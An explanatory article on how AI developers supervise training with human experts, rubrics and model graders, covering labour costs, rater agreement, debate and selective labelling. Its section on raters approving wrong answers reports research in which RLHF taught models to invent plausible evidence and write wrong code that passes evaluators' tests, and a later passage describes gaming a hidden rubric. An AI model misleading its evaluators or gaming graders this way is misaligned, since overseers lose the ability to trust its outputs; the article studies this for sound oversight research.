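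Once experts have written a rubric for a prompt, a grader can apply it to every later answer to that prompt, from any model. Experts at Mercor, a company that recruits them for AI developers, consult others in their field before writing criteria, according to Gold in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (CNN, February 2026). Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, discusses why AI companies need rubrics more than raw text in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* (Conversations with Tyler). A rubric becomes outdated when nearly every answer earns full marks or the policy develops a fault that no criterion covers, but an expert can then add a criterion without starting again.

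Grading is the least reusable form of supervision. Each grade applies to one answer, which the policy learns from in one or a few updates. After that, the grade is useful only for training a reward model or checking a model grader. But graders can also write corrections. Alice Chiao, a physician who works through Mercor, told CNN that she steps in when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe and writes a better one. Her correction also serves as an example of a good answer, and it forms a preference pair with the original.

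Auditors examine a trained model and report what is wrong with it, as OpenAI's staff did before the April 2025 update. Their report covers one version, so someone has to repeat the work for the next, although the prompts that exposed a fault can be kept as tests for later versions. Some prompts soon become too easy. According to the Swedish news report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (Dagens PS), Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who works for the data company Surge AI, devises problems that he is sure no model will solve for two years, then watches ChatGPT answer them in half an hour. A prompt asking for a difficult letter should stay useful longer, because it has no single correct answer.

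### Current prices

Most published prices come from companies that sell this labour. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* gives Mercor's own figures: an average of $105 an hour, $50 for generalists who check and annotate output, and up to $350 for experts in psychiatry. The average on Mercor's website was $86 in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Dagens PS later found it listed as $111, while Foody put the average at about $125. Pay may have risen, or Mercor may be filling more of its higher-paid jobs.

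For writing, Mercor has advertised up to $150 an hour for poets, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. For advice, Dagens PS lists hourly rates of $60 to $150 for lawyers and $110 to $250 for doctors.

Pay across the trade is much lower. The average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, according to data Mercor compiled from three job sites. The job board AITraining.jobs, whose owner also finds experts for AI companies, lists a higher figure in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). Its median advertised rate in December 2026 was $50 across 49 platforms, with a typical range of $35 to $150.

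Pay can depend as much on the platform as on the profession. For legal, medical and financial work open to US residents, the same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* shows a median advertised rate of $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Some of this gap must reflect different jobs under one heading, and people don't necessarily earn the advertised rates.

The developer also pays the recruiter. Mercor pays its contractors 60% to 70% of what it bills clients, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. An expert who earns $105 an hour therefore costs the developer $150 to $175 an hour.

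An analyst at PitchBook, a financial data company, told CNN that the market was worth at least $17 billion. The sellers' reported revenue accounts for only part of this. Later in 2026, annualised revenue before paying contractors was $2 billion at Mercor, over $1 billion at Handshake and $500 million at Micro1, according to Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch. That list omits other large suppliers, including Surge AI and Scale AI, and the analyst may have counted more than expert labour.

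The newest figures are also the hardest to interpret. In November 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation and that more than five million experts in its network were "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Few of them can be working regularly. That summer, Mercor was paying contractors a little over $4 million a day, or about 80 cents for each of five million people. At $111 an hour, that would pay for about 36,000 hours, a full day's work for about 4,500 people.

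### The price of one training run

A run like the last phase of R1's training, with 512 answers at each of 400 steps, produces 204,800 answers. If one person spends ten minutes grading each answer, the work takes 34,133 hours and costs $3.6 million at $105 an hour. The table uses the same hourly rate for the other kinds of work.

| Work | Amount | Time each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers to professional tasks | 1,000 | 7 hours | $735,000 |
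| Preference labels for a reward model | 66,000 | 10 minutes | $1.2 million |
| Rubrics | 12,519 | 1 hour | $1.3 million |
| Grades for every answer in the run | 204,800 | 10 minutes | $3.6 million |
| Comparisons to audit one model | 1,980 | 1 hour | $208,000 |

The estimates of seven hours and of one hour per audit comparison come from GDPval, and the other times are assumptions. DeepSeek used 66,000 preference pairs, which a model labelled. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on 12,519 medical prompts, with rubrics written by models. The audit follows the design of GDPval, which collected three answers to each of 220 tasks and had three experts judge each answer.

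The $3.6 million is an upper bound on the share of grading done by people, because it assumes they grade every answer with no help from rules or models. The total could still be higher if each answer took longer or the developer paid more per hour. If each answer took an hour, as the GDPval comparisons did, the cost would be $21.5 million. At ten minutes per answer, the recruiter's share would bring the developer's bill to between $5.1 million and $6.0 million.

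Rubrics cost less than grading for the same run. With 16 answers per prompt, 204,800 answers come from 12,800 prompts, so the rubrics in the table would cover almost all of them for a little over a third of the cost of grading. The rubrics could also be reused in the next run, while grading that run's answers would cost another $3.6 million. Writing one rubric takes an hour, as long as grading six answers, so the rubric takes less time once a prompt gets more than six answers. Mahmoud and colleagues went through their prompts five times. At 16 answers each time, grading one prompt's answers by hand would take more than 13 hours.

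An hour per rubric may be an underestimate. Each GDPval task went through an average of five human reviews. If five people each spent 15 minutes reviewing every rubric, the total would rise from $1.3 million to $3.0 million, still less than the cost of grading one run.

DeepSeek estimated that the computing for R1's own training cost $82,000, not counting the base model. Grading the answers from the last phase by hand would cost more than 40 times as much. A large developer could still afford to grade one short run this way, since Mercor alone pays its contractors more than $3.6 million a day. But a run as long as R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million answers, would cost about $93 million to grade, and developers usually need several runs to find settings that work.

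### What model graders cost

A model grader costs far less than the $17.50 per answer for the person in this example, though its price varies with the length of the answers and the number of criteria. If a weak grader costs one cent per answer, grading the whole run would cost about $2,000. A grader 20 times as expensive, which was the minimum price gap between the two graders in Yang and colleagues' experiments, would cost about $41,000. For slightly less, people could spend ten minutes on one answer in every hundred.

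If experts write the rubrics, using the weak grader saves only 3% of what the rubrics cost. Policies exploit weak graders much more often, so a developer who has spent $1.3 million on rubrics would be unwise to economise on the grader. Developers still commonly use cheap graders, partly because of the price gap, according to Mahmoud and colleagues. The saving matters more when models also write the rubrics, because grading is then a larger share of the total cost.

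Cost also led OpenAI to train an automated grader for GDPval. The grader agreed with experts almost as often as they agreed with one another (66% versus 71%), but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

### Delay and scarce experts

It is hard to speed up training by paying for more graders, because the policy can't learn from its answers until they are scored. At ten minutes each, the 512 answers in one step take 85 hours to grade. Fifty graders would finish a step in about 1.7 hours and the whole run in 85 working days, or four months, whereas R1's own training took about four days. With 512 graders working at once, the run would take a little over eight working days, but they would all have to be available at the same time, and the slowest would hold up each step. Experts who write rubrics don't cause this delay, because they can finish before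 training starts.

Some experts are also hard to find. According to Dagens PS, Foody says AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. He has an interest in describing his product as scarce, but grading the 204,800 answers from a single run would take 22 people a year at 30 hours a week each. Robin Palmer, a screenwriter, works those hours teaching models creative writing through Mercor. She told CBS News that she looks for problems such as weak structure and clumsy transitions.

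Developers need more experts when tastes differ. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics to make a model funnier. Foody told CNN that people disagree about what is funny, so the work needs experts who know the humour of different places. If ten audiences each needed their own rubrics, the developer would have to find ten groups of comedians, and the $1.3 million would become $13 million.

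### Confidentiality

Outside experts see a developer's unreleased answers and the criteria it trains on. Job postings therefore seldom name the developer, and workers must sign non-disclosure agreements, according to CBS News. These agreements don't protect against data breaches at recruiters. After a breach at Mercor in March 2026, Meta indefinitely suspended its work with it, although Mercor said the effect on customers' and contractors' data was "very limited", Outlook Business reports. Suppliers can also sell the same data to several developers, which spreads the cost of expert work, but the data then gives no buyer an advantage over the others.

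Confidentiality also limits what experts can teach. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, Foody explains that many businesses won't give AI companies the data needed to automate their work, so developers hire former employees, who can describe how the work is done but usually can't hand over real files. GDPval left out tasks that required personally identifiable information or proprietary software. These limits exclude much of the most useful material for training models to give advice. A lawyer can invent a tenant's dispute over a deposit, but it will include only the complications the lawyer thought of.

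### Working conditions

Mercor's applicants have a video interview with an AI system. Once hired, they must install software that tracks their time, partly to stop them from using AI to critique the AI. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that some had been caught doing this, Mint reports. If a developer buys human grades to check a model grader, but workers secretly used a similar model to produce them, the check may repeat the grader's mistakes.

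The work can also differ from what people expected. Katie Williams applied for what she thought was a video editing job paying up to $45 an hour, and has spent about six months captioning clips and rating generated videos. She jokes that she is training AI to take her job. Her co-workers have similar misgivings but feel they have few other options.

Conditions elsewhere can be much worse. Dagens PS cites a report by Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, about a company that promised Swedish-speaking data labellers at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. Another worker wrote that a platform had closed their account over alleged cheating, which they denied, and left $3,000 of work unpaid. On Reddit, people complain of unpaid tests and of interviews that don't lead to work. These individual complaints don't show how common such treatment is, but low or uncertain pay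 gives people a reason to rush, and judging a long answer carefully takes time. Because workers sign non-disclosure agreements, outsiders can rarely find out what a particular model's labellers earned or how long they spent on each answer.

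## How far human judgement can be trusted, and what assistance adds

Collecting more human judgements makes the reward signal more accurate if the judges differ only by random mistakes, but not if they share a blind spot or want different things.

### How much readers agree about writing

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested expert and ordinary readers on the same texts. They asked 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing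 which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

The table shows how often each group chose the AI text and how closely its members agreed, measured by kappa. The first two rows convert the paper's odds ratios into shares.

| AI text and question | Experts choosing AI | Expert kappa | General readers choosing AI | General kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, writing quality | 27% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.08 |
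| Prompted, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 0.58 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, writing quality | 58% | 0.67 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 0.54 | 80% | 0.26 |

If both choices are equally common, a kappa of 0.08 means that two readers agree 54% of the time, and 0.41 means about 71%. One general reader's verdict on quality is therefore a poor guide to the next reader's. Averaging many such verdicts produces a clear result, but for the prompted texts it is the opposite of the experts' result.

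General readers and experts also gave different reasons for their preferences. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to analyse the same experiment with fewer general readers. Those readers mostly cited flow, clarity and whether a text was easy to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The experts' preferences may partly reflect their training, since the human excerpts came from writers trained in the same way. Short imitations also can't show how either group would judge a whole story.

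How much human judges agree depends heavily on the question. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects published figures, including a kappa of 0.19 for three comedians rating the originality of jokes and an average of 0.17 for manuscript reviewers across 48 studies. Experts deciding whether a story has an unreliable narrator reached more than 0.7, probably because the term has a fairly clear definition. But judges can also agree on broader questions. In *RAVEL* (2026), pairs of annotators from a pool of 36 people with writing expertise scored texts by language models with a kappa of 0.71. Research on essay grading, which *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reviews, suggests that such agreement comes from training graders and resolving their disputes, since even trained graders don't converge on one true score on their own.

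### Where model judges differ from people

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, collected 4,729 comparisons of writing quality, more than half of them made by experts. GPT-4o matched the human choice 40.9% of the time, worse than guessing, and o3, the best general model tested, reached 64.3%. Those models are now old, but the experiment also shows how much a little expert work can add. A small model trained on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs, each paired with an expert's edited version, reached 74.3%.

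Nine professional writers then ranked new texts that this model had scored from 1 to 10. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the two scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A developer using such a model could therefore ignore small score differences, which GRPO would otherwise magnify.

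Newer model judges still rate writing differently from people. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people gave human-written stories an average of 3.44 for fluency and AI-written ones 3.63, a difference that could easily be chance. The model judge gave the human stories 4.43 and every AI story 5.

Adding more model judges may not help, because they can share the same preferences. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found that two judges from different companies agreed with each other at a rate above 0.7 on every aspect of a literature review, even where they agreed poorly with experts. The experts agreed with one another at a rate of 0.861 on overall usefulness, so subjectivity alone doesn't explain the gap. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had clinical specialists and language models rank the same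 medical answers. The model judges usually picked the same winner as the specialists, but the average rank correlation between a panel of them and the specialists was −0.067, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

### Mistakes and differences of taste

Model judges look better in other comparisons. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time and with the model judge 89.9%. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge comparing research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58%.

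The second result has two possible explanations. Suppose every expert has the same standard but picks the better report only 70% of the time. Two experts would then agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, and a judge that always picked the better report would agree with each expert 70% of the time. Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but 70% of experts prefer one report and 30% the other. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would produce the same figures. In the first case the judge is more accurate than any one expert, while in the second it only matches the majority's taste. The experiment used only ten pairs of reports, so the percentages are also uncertain.

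A developer can tell the two explanations apart by asking the same people again some weeks later. Those who made a mistake will often change their verdict, while those with a settled taste will usually repeat it. Strong preferences in opposite directions are another sign of taste. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found such a split among readers who compared scientific texts with a model's revisions. Readers tended to find the revisions clearer, but on trustworthiness some strongly preferred the original and others the revision.

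Averaging is the right response to mistakes, but it can produce a result that nobody wants when tastes differ. Suppose half of a panel likes spare prose and the other half likes a story that explains its characters' feelings. They score three versions of a story out of 10:

| Version | Readers who like spare prose | Readers who like explanation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare | 9 | 3 | 6.0 |
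| Explanatory | 3 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Compromise | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

GRPO would give the compromise an advantage of +1.41 and each of the others −0.71. Training would make the model better at writing stories that both groups find mediocre, although a separate model for each group could score 9 with its own readers. The result also depends on who is recruited. If readers who like spare prose make up more than 7/12 of the panel (about 58%), training would favour the spare version instead.

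Majority voting also hides minority views. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted models, but that figure counts the majority verdict of three experts on each pair. Individual experts chose the human text about 73% of the time. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that disagreement between experts often reflects their different standards, and that developers lose this information if they treat the disagreement as noise.

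Even good expert labels are therefore reliable only for a particular audience. The small model that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained on experts' edits matched only 51.0% of the general public's votes in their benchmark. Every model had trouble predicting those votes, so some of the failure may be noise, but the experts' standards were evidently a poor guide to what the public chose.

### When raters approve wrong answers

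Taste can't explain errors on questions that have a correct answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used such questions to test whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Each task used 250 questions.

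For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. They chose the two easiest because evaluators in a pilot had written roughly that many simple tests themselves.

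The table shows how often evaluators were wrong before and after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

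Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the trained models' answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote.

The evaluators worked under time pressure. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so most evaluators could read only a fraction of it and had to rely on the model's argument. The correct answers came from people who had no time limit. The experiment therefore shows how hurried judgement fails, not that people can't judge such answers at all. But the evaluators were not careless. They earned twice as much for a correct verdict on a passage, and they made more mistakes on the trained model's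 programs than on the original's despite spending slightly longer on them.

The programming evaluators were students, and most relied on simple tests. An expert might have looked for the unusual inputs on which the programs failed, but Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability or vary the time limit. A model they trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small and date from 2023, so the error rates aren't estimates for current systems.

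*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) shows what expertise adds in judging advice. It examined 8,930 replies by GPT-5.6 to people who were venting or seeking advice on Reddit. The model answered each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. As a friend, it endorsed the person's view of events more often and offered another view less often, while as a therapist it did the opposite.

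Ordinary raters found the versions about equally helpful. Their majority vote caught only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified, and wrongly flagged 14% of the other replies. If 30 of 100 replies endorsed the user's view, the vote would flag 18 of them and about 10 of the others. Two language models that applied the written criteria agreed substantially with the clinical raters. A model given an expert's definition judges this fault better than a group of people without clinical training, however many a developer hires.

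### What a critique or a debate adds

If people miss faults because they lack time or knowledge, a model could point out the faults and let people make the final judgement. Saunders and colleagues tested such critiques in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues tested them on programming errors in 2024. Wen and colleagues note that the 2022 experiment included subtle, misleading errors but that most other early tests of assistance did not.

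Help of this kind works well when people have specific requirements to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gave people an assistant for reviewing cases in which a court may rule against a debtor who hasn't responded. The assistant alone was more accurate than unassisted reviewers, and reviewers who used it were more accurate still. Accuracy improved most on items such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment, which the assistant alone already checked much better than people did.

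Without an answer key, it is harder to know whether a critique has helped. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used an AI-written critique to rate a conference paper and gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement among the four participants (a standard deviation of 0.4, compared with 1.8 for the reviewers) could mean that the critique showed them the paper's real merits or that it gave them all the same opinion. One participant who consulted the paper itself warned that the critique might be biased, but the AI found no faults when it assessed its own critique.

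In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides. This is meant to keep the person from depending on one source. Short debates didn't help people judge answers about a long text, but later experiments found benefits when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with 507 people and no hidden text. Participants first chose between two statements about a little-known technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. A comparison group questioned a single adviser that argued for one statement, which was false half the time. About half the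 participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

| Assistance | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one person deciding | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because that group started below 50% and even random answers after the debate would have raised its score by 8.7 points. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than guessing. But the people in the third row had also read a debate before they discussed it, and the two groups' combined score rose from about 47% to 61%, which is hard to attribute to chance. Discussing the debate added nothing. The last row is a reanalysis of the same people's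 answers as group votes, so it isn't independent evidence.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser did not improve it overall.

Debate therefore appears to raise accuracy and not only confidence. Confidence also helped predict accuracy in the trial by Carro and colleagues. Among people who had read debates, 61.3% of all final answers were correct, compared with 75.0% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of answers met that threshold, so a developer who kept only those would need to collect about 3.6 times as many judgements to end up with the same number.

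Replacing the human judge with a model gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. Both models were far more accurate before the debate than people were after it. Human judges benefited more because they had more to learn, so their larger gain is not a reason to prefer them on questions of fact.

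All of these debates concerned questions with known answers. Two debaters could argue over which of two cover letters is better, but if readers want different things, both debaters may be right, and the more persuasive one would win. A debate could still expose a false claim in a letter or a missing warning in medical advice.

### Faults that nobody listed

Defenders of human supervision argue that people, even though they disagree with each other and miss errors, can notice faults that no one thought to write into the criteria. A grader with a fixed rubric can't do this, however consistently it applies the criteria. OpenAI's testers, for example, felt that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was slightly off.

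Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, provide some of the best evidence for this. They had GPT-5.5 propose research questions based on the background to published papers. In 50 cases, two experts and two model judges then compared its best proposal with the question the paper had pursued, assessing how non-obvious each was.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the published question | Tie |
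|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts reported that many of GPT-5.5's questions sounded like research gaps but were narrow and stayed too close to one of the background papers. The rubric had no criterion for this. The obvious automatic check, measuring how similar in meaning each question was to its background papers, did not detect the problem either, because the published questions scored as more similar than GPT-5.5's.

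The researchers then turned the experts' complaint into two new criteria. The first measured dependence on a single source, with lower scores being better. Gemini gave the published questions an average of 0.47 out of 3 and the models' best questions between 1.00 and 1.55. The second criterion, whether a question only called for diagnosis of a problem, showed almost no difference. A model judge could therefore recognise the fault once someone had described it well. The evidence comes from only two experts, who agreed in 60% of cases, and from research questions rather than prose.

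The experiment on imitating authors supports the same conclusion for prose. Experts tended to dislike excerpts that an AI detector identified as machine-written, and measurable features of style, mainly cliché density, accounted for only 16.4% of that tendency. Most of what put the experts off was something the researchers had not measured. Some of it may have been prejudice against prose that sounds like AI, though nobody told the experts which excerpts were machine-written. The general readers showed no such aversion, so noticing faults that nobody has listed seems to depend more on who the readers are than on how many there are.

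## How people and graders share the work in current training

Once an expert has described a fault, a grader can check every answer for it, so developers can use both people and graders. Graders can do the scoring, while people write the criteria and judge doubtful cases, the two tasks where graders are weakest.

### Labelling only the doubtful cases

In selective labelling, a grader judges every case and people label only those it is likely to get wrong. A human label is worth collecting only if the person is more reliable than the grader on that case. The writing judge that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained agreed with an individual writer 55% of the time when its two scores were nearly equal, and 80% when they were far apart. If two writers agree with each other 70% of the time in both situations, replacing this judge with a writer would raise agreement by 15 percentage points when the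 scores are nearly equal but lower it by 10 when they are far apart.

A small score gap reveals that a grader is unsure, but graders can also be confidently wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for both kinds of error by training a reward model on another model's labels and checking which labels it fails to reproduce. The reward model learns the patterns that most of the labels share, so it tends to disagree with isolated mistakes. The method, developed at Microsoft, has six steps:

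1. GPT-4o labels every preference pair, following a description of the task and the user's criteria.
2. A reward model trains on these labels. For each pair, the researchers subtract its score for the rejected answer from its score for the preferred one, and sort the pairs by this margin.
3. They look for two bends in the sorted curve. Above the upper bend, the "elbow", the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o's labels, and most of them are right. Below the lower bend, the "knee", many are wrong.
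4. A strongly negative margin suggests a wrong label, so the method reverses it without asking anyone. The cut-off is the elbow's margin with the sign changed. If the elbow is at +2, the method reverses the label of a pair at −3.
5. People label the next most doubtful pairs, starting from that cut-off.
6. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the pairs that GPT-4o probably labelled correctly. Then the cycle repeats.

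The researchers ran the cycle on a random quarter of the data. In each round, people labelled 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole dataset. The final reward model then labelled all the data.

The method was tested on two public datasets: HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 comparisons of an assistant's replies, and TL;DR, which has 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. With people labelling 6% of the HH-RLHF data, agreement with the human labels on unseen pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With people labelling 7% of the TL;DR data, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Training another reward model on the fully relabelled data raised agreement to 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

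Human labels for 6% of the pairs can directly correct at most 6% of the dataset, so most of the 14.9-point gain on HH-RLHF must come from the automatic reversals and from the reward model applying what it learned to similar pairs. The gain also depended heavily on which pairs people labelled. Xu and colleagues report that each human label added 15.9 times as much accuracy on HH-RLHF as it did when they chose pairs at random, which implies that labelling randomly chosen pairs gained only about one point.

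They also used the labels to train a small language model. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's answers to those the same model gave before preference training.

| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

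RLTHF's leads over full human labelling are only about twice the standard error for 4,000 test prompts, so it is safer to say that RLTHF is about as good than that it is better.

How the human labels were added to the training data also made a large difference. In a test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy on HH-RLHF stayed at about 75% after five rounds without human labels. Adding human labels without repeating them or removing doubtful pairs raised it only to 75.8%, while the full method reached 87.7%. A developer who buys a few thousand expert labels and simply adds them to a large set of model labels may therefore see almost no benefit.

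### Why 6% is a best case

These experiments used no new human labels. Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels from the two datasets and reversed 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, because a reward model trained on the complete set disagreed with them. They then treated the altered labels as the truth. A reward model can probably predict these labels more easily than people's actual choices, and altering them required a human label for every pair.

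The researchers argue that the reversals correct careless labelling, and some evidence supports this. On HH-RLHF, training on the altered labels produced a win rate of 55.7%, compared with 51.0% for the original human labels. But a language model judged those answers. Where tastes differ, the same procedure would also reverse the sincere choices of a minority.

With writing, the pairs that a grader scores with low confidence are often those on which readers disagree, so one label per pair would not be enough. At the rates used earlier, collecting three labels on each of the 6% of pairs with the lowest confidence in a set of 66,000 would still cost only about $208,000, compared with $1.2 million for one label on every pair.

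A more serious weakness of selective labelling is that it can miss the grader's consistent biases. If GPT-4o always prefers the more flattering of two letters, the reward model learns the same preference and agrees strongly with GPT-4o on those pairs, so they end up among the easy cases that people don't label. RLTHF includes a check on the easy cases, but it covers less than 0.1% of the data. For HH-RLHF that is at most 161 pairs, and a bias that affected 2% of them would appear in about three. Such a check can reveal that the grader has misunderstood the task, but it could easily miss a specific bias. Developers who label selectively should therefore also spend part of their budget on a larger random sample of the confident cases, even though those labels will mostly match the grader's.

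### How far a budget of labels goes

RLTHF examines which cases people should label. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (June 2026) tests how much a model can learn about a judge's taste from a given number of labels. In it, Girit, Shor and colleagues at Fulcrum, a company that studies AI agents, had an AI agent try to please a judge whose criteria it could not see.

The agent writes instructions for composing poems, and a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, follows them. The judge scores each poem against a hidden rubric based on the style of poets such as Milton, with partial credit for each feature. Every score costs the agent one label from its budget. It can revise its instructions as often as the budget allows, and the researchers test the final version on new topics. They place the result on a common scale:

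normalised score = (S − S_blind) / (S_visible − S_blind)

Here S is the judge's average score for the agent's poems, S_blind is the average when the poet has no guidance, and S_visible is the average for instructions written with the rubric in view. A score of 0.5 means the agent has achieved half the improvement over no guidance that seeing the rubric would give. A score above 1 is possible, because seeing the rubric doesn't guarantee the best instructions.

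Fulcrum ran four models as agents against five judges, three times each, with budgets of up to 10,000 labels. Scores generally rose smoothly as the budget grew, but not for every model. Claude Fable 5 did best with smaller budgets but didn't improve at the largest one, where it scored close to the older Claude Opus 4.6. The agents tended to leave labels unused, so a plateau doesn't prove that using more labels wouldn't have helped. Fulcrum later roughly doubled performance on tasks of this kind by changing the agents' prompts and scaffolding, the software around the model.

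In one run, Fable 5 had 1,000 labels to learn which poems the Milton judge, the hardest of the five judges, scores highly. Generic instructions to write as a skilled poet scored 3.3, and free verse did slightly worse. High Romantic style scored 4.1, which gave the agent a style to build on. It then compared high- and low-scoring poems, added promising features one by one, and tested whether removing them lowered the score. The final instructions scored 6.19 on new topics, closing 91% of the gap between the score with no guidance and the score with access to the rubric. The batches listed for this run add up to only 478 labels.

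If people supplied those labels at the earlier rate of $17.50 each, the run would cost about $8,400. But Fulcrum's judge was a model, Opus 4.6, applying one fixed rubric, and human readers are less consistent. If their scores varied twice as much around the average, the agent would need four times as many labels for the same precision, or about 1,900, costing $33,000. If the readers had different tastes, the agent would have no single hidden rubric to discover, and more labels would only teach it an average of their tastes.

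A model that can learn a judge's taste from a few hundred scores can learn the judge's mistakes just as quickly. Girit and colleagues measured success with the same judge that supplied the labels, so their experiment can't show whether anyone else would find the poems better. It does suggest that keeping a rubric secret does little to stop a model from gaming it, because a model in training receives far more scores than the agent used here.

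### Recipes that developers have published

The developers who describe their training in most detail now rely on language models to grade tasks that have no answer key. DeepSeek did this before R1: the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using V3's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. Taking six votes instead of one raised V3's accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%, though Jia and colleagues' tests showed that this benchmark is a poor guide to how well a model judges prose.

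DeepSeek limited preference rewards to 400 steps of R1's training. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it combined reasoning, tool use and general requests in one round of reinforcement learning that lasted thousands of steps. A language model graded the general requests, using a separate rubric for each one. DeepSeek also stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation. It did not publish tests showing which change made longer training safe, or how safe it was for writing.

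*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further. For tasks that are hard to check, it replaces conventional scalar reward models with the policy itself, which grades answers using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both the model's writing and its grading, so the grader stays as capable as the policy, whereas a fixed reward model falls behind. But if the model writes a boring plot because it can't recognise one, it won't mark the plot down when grading.

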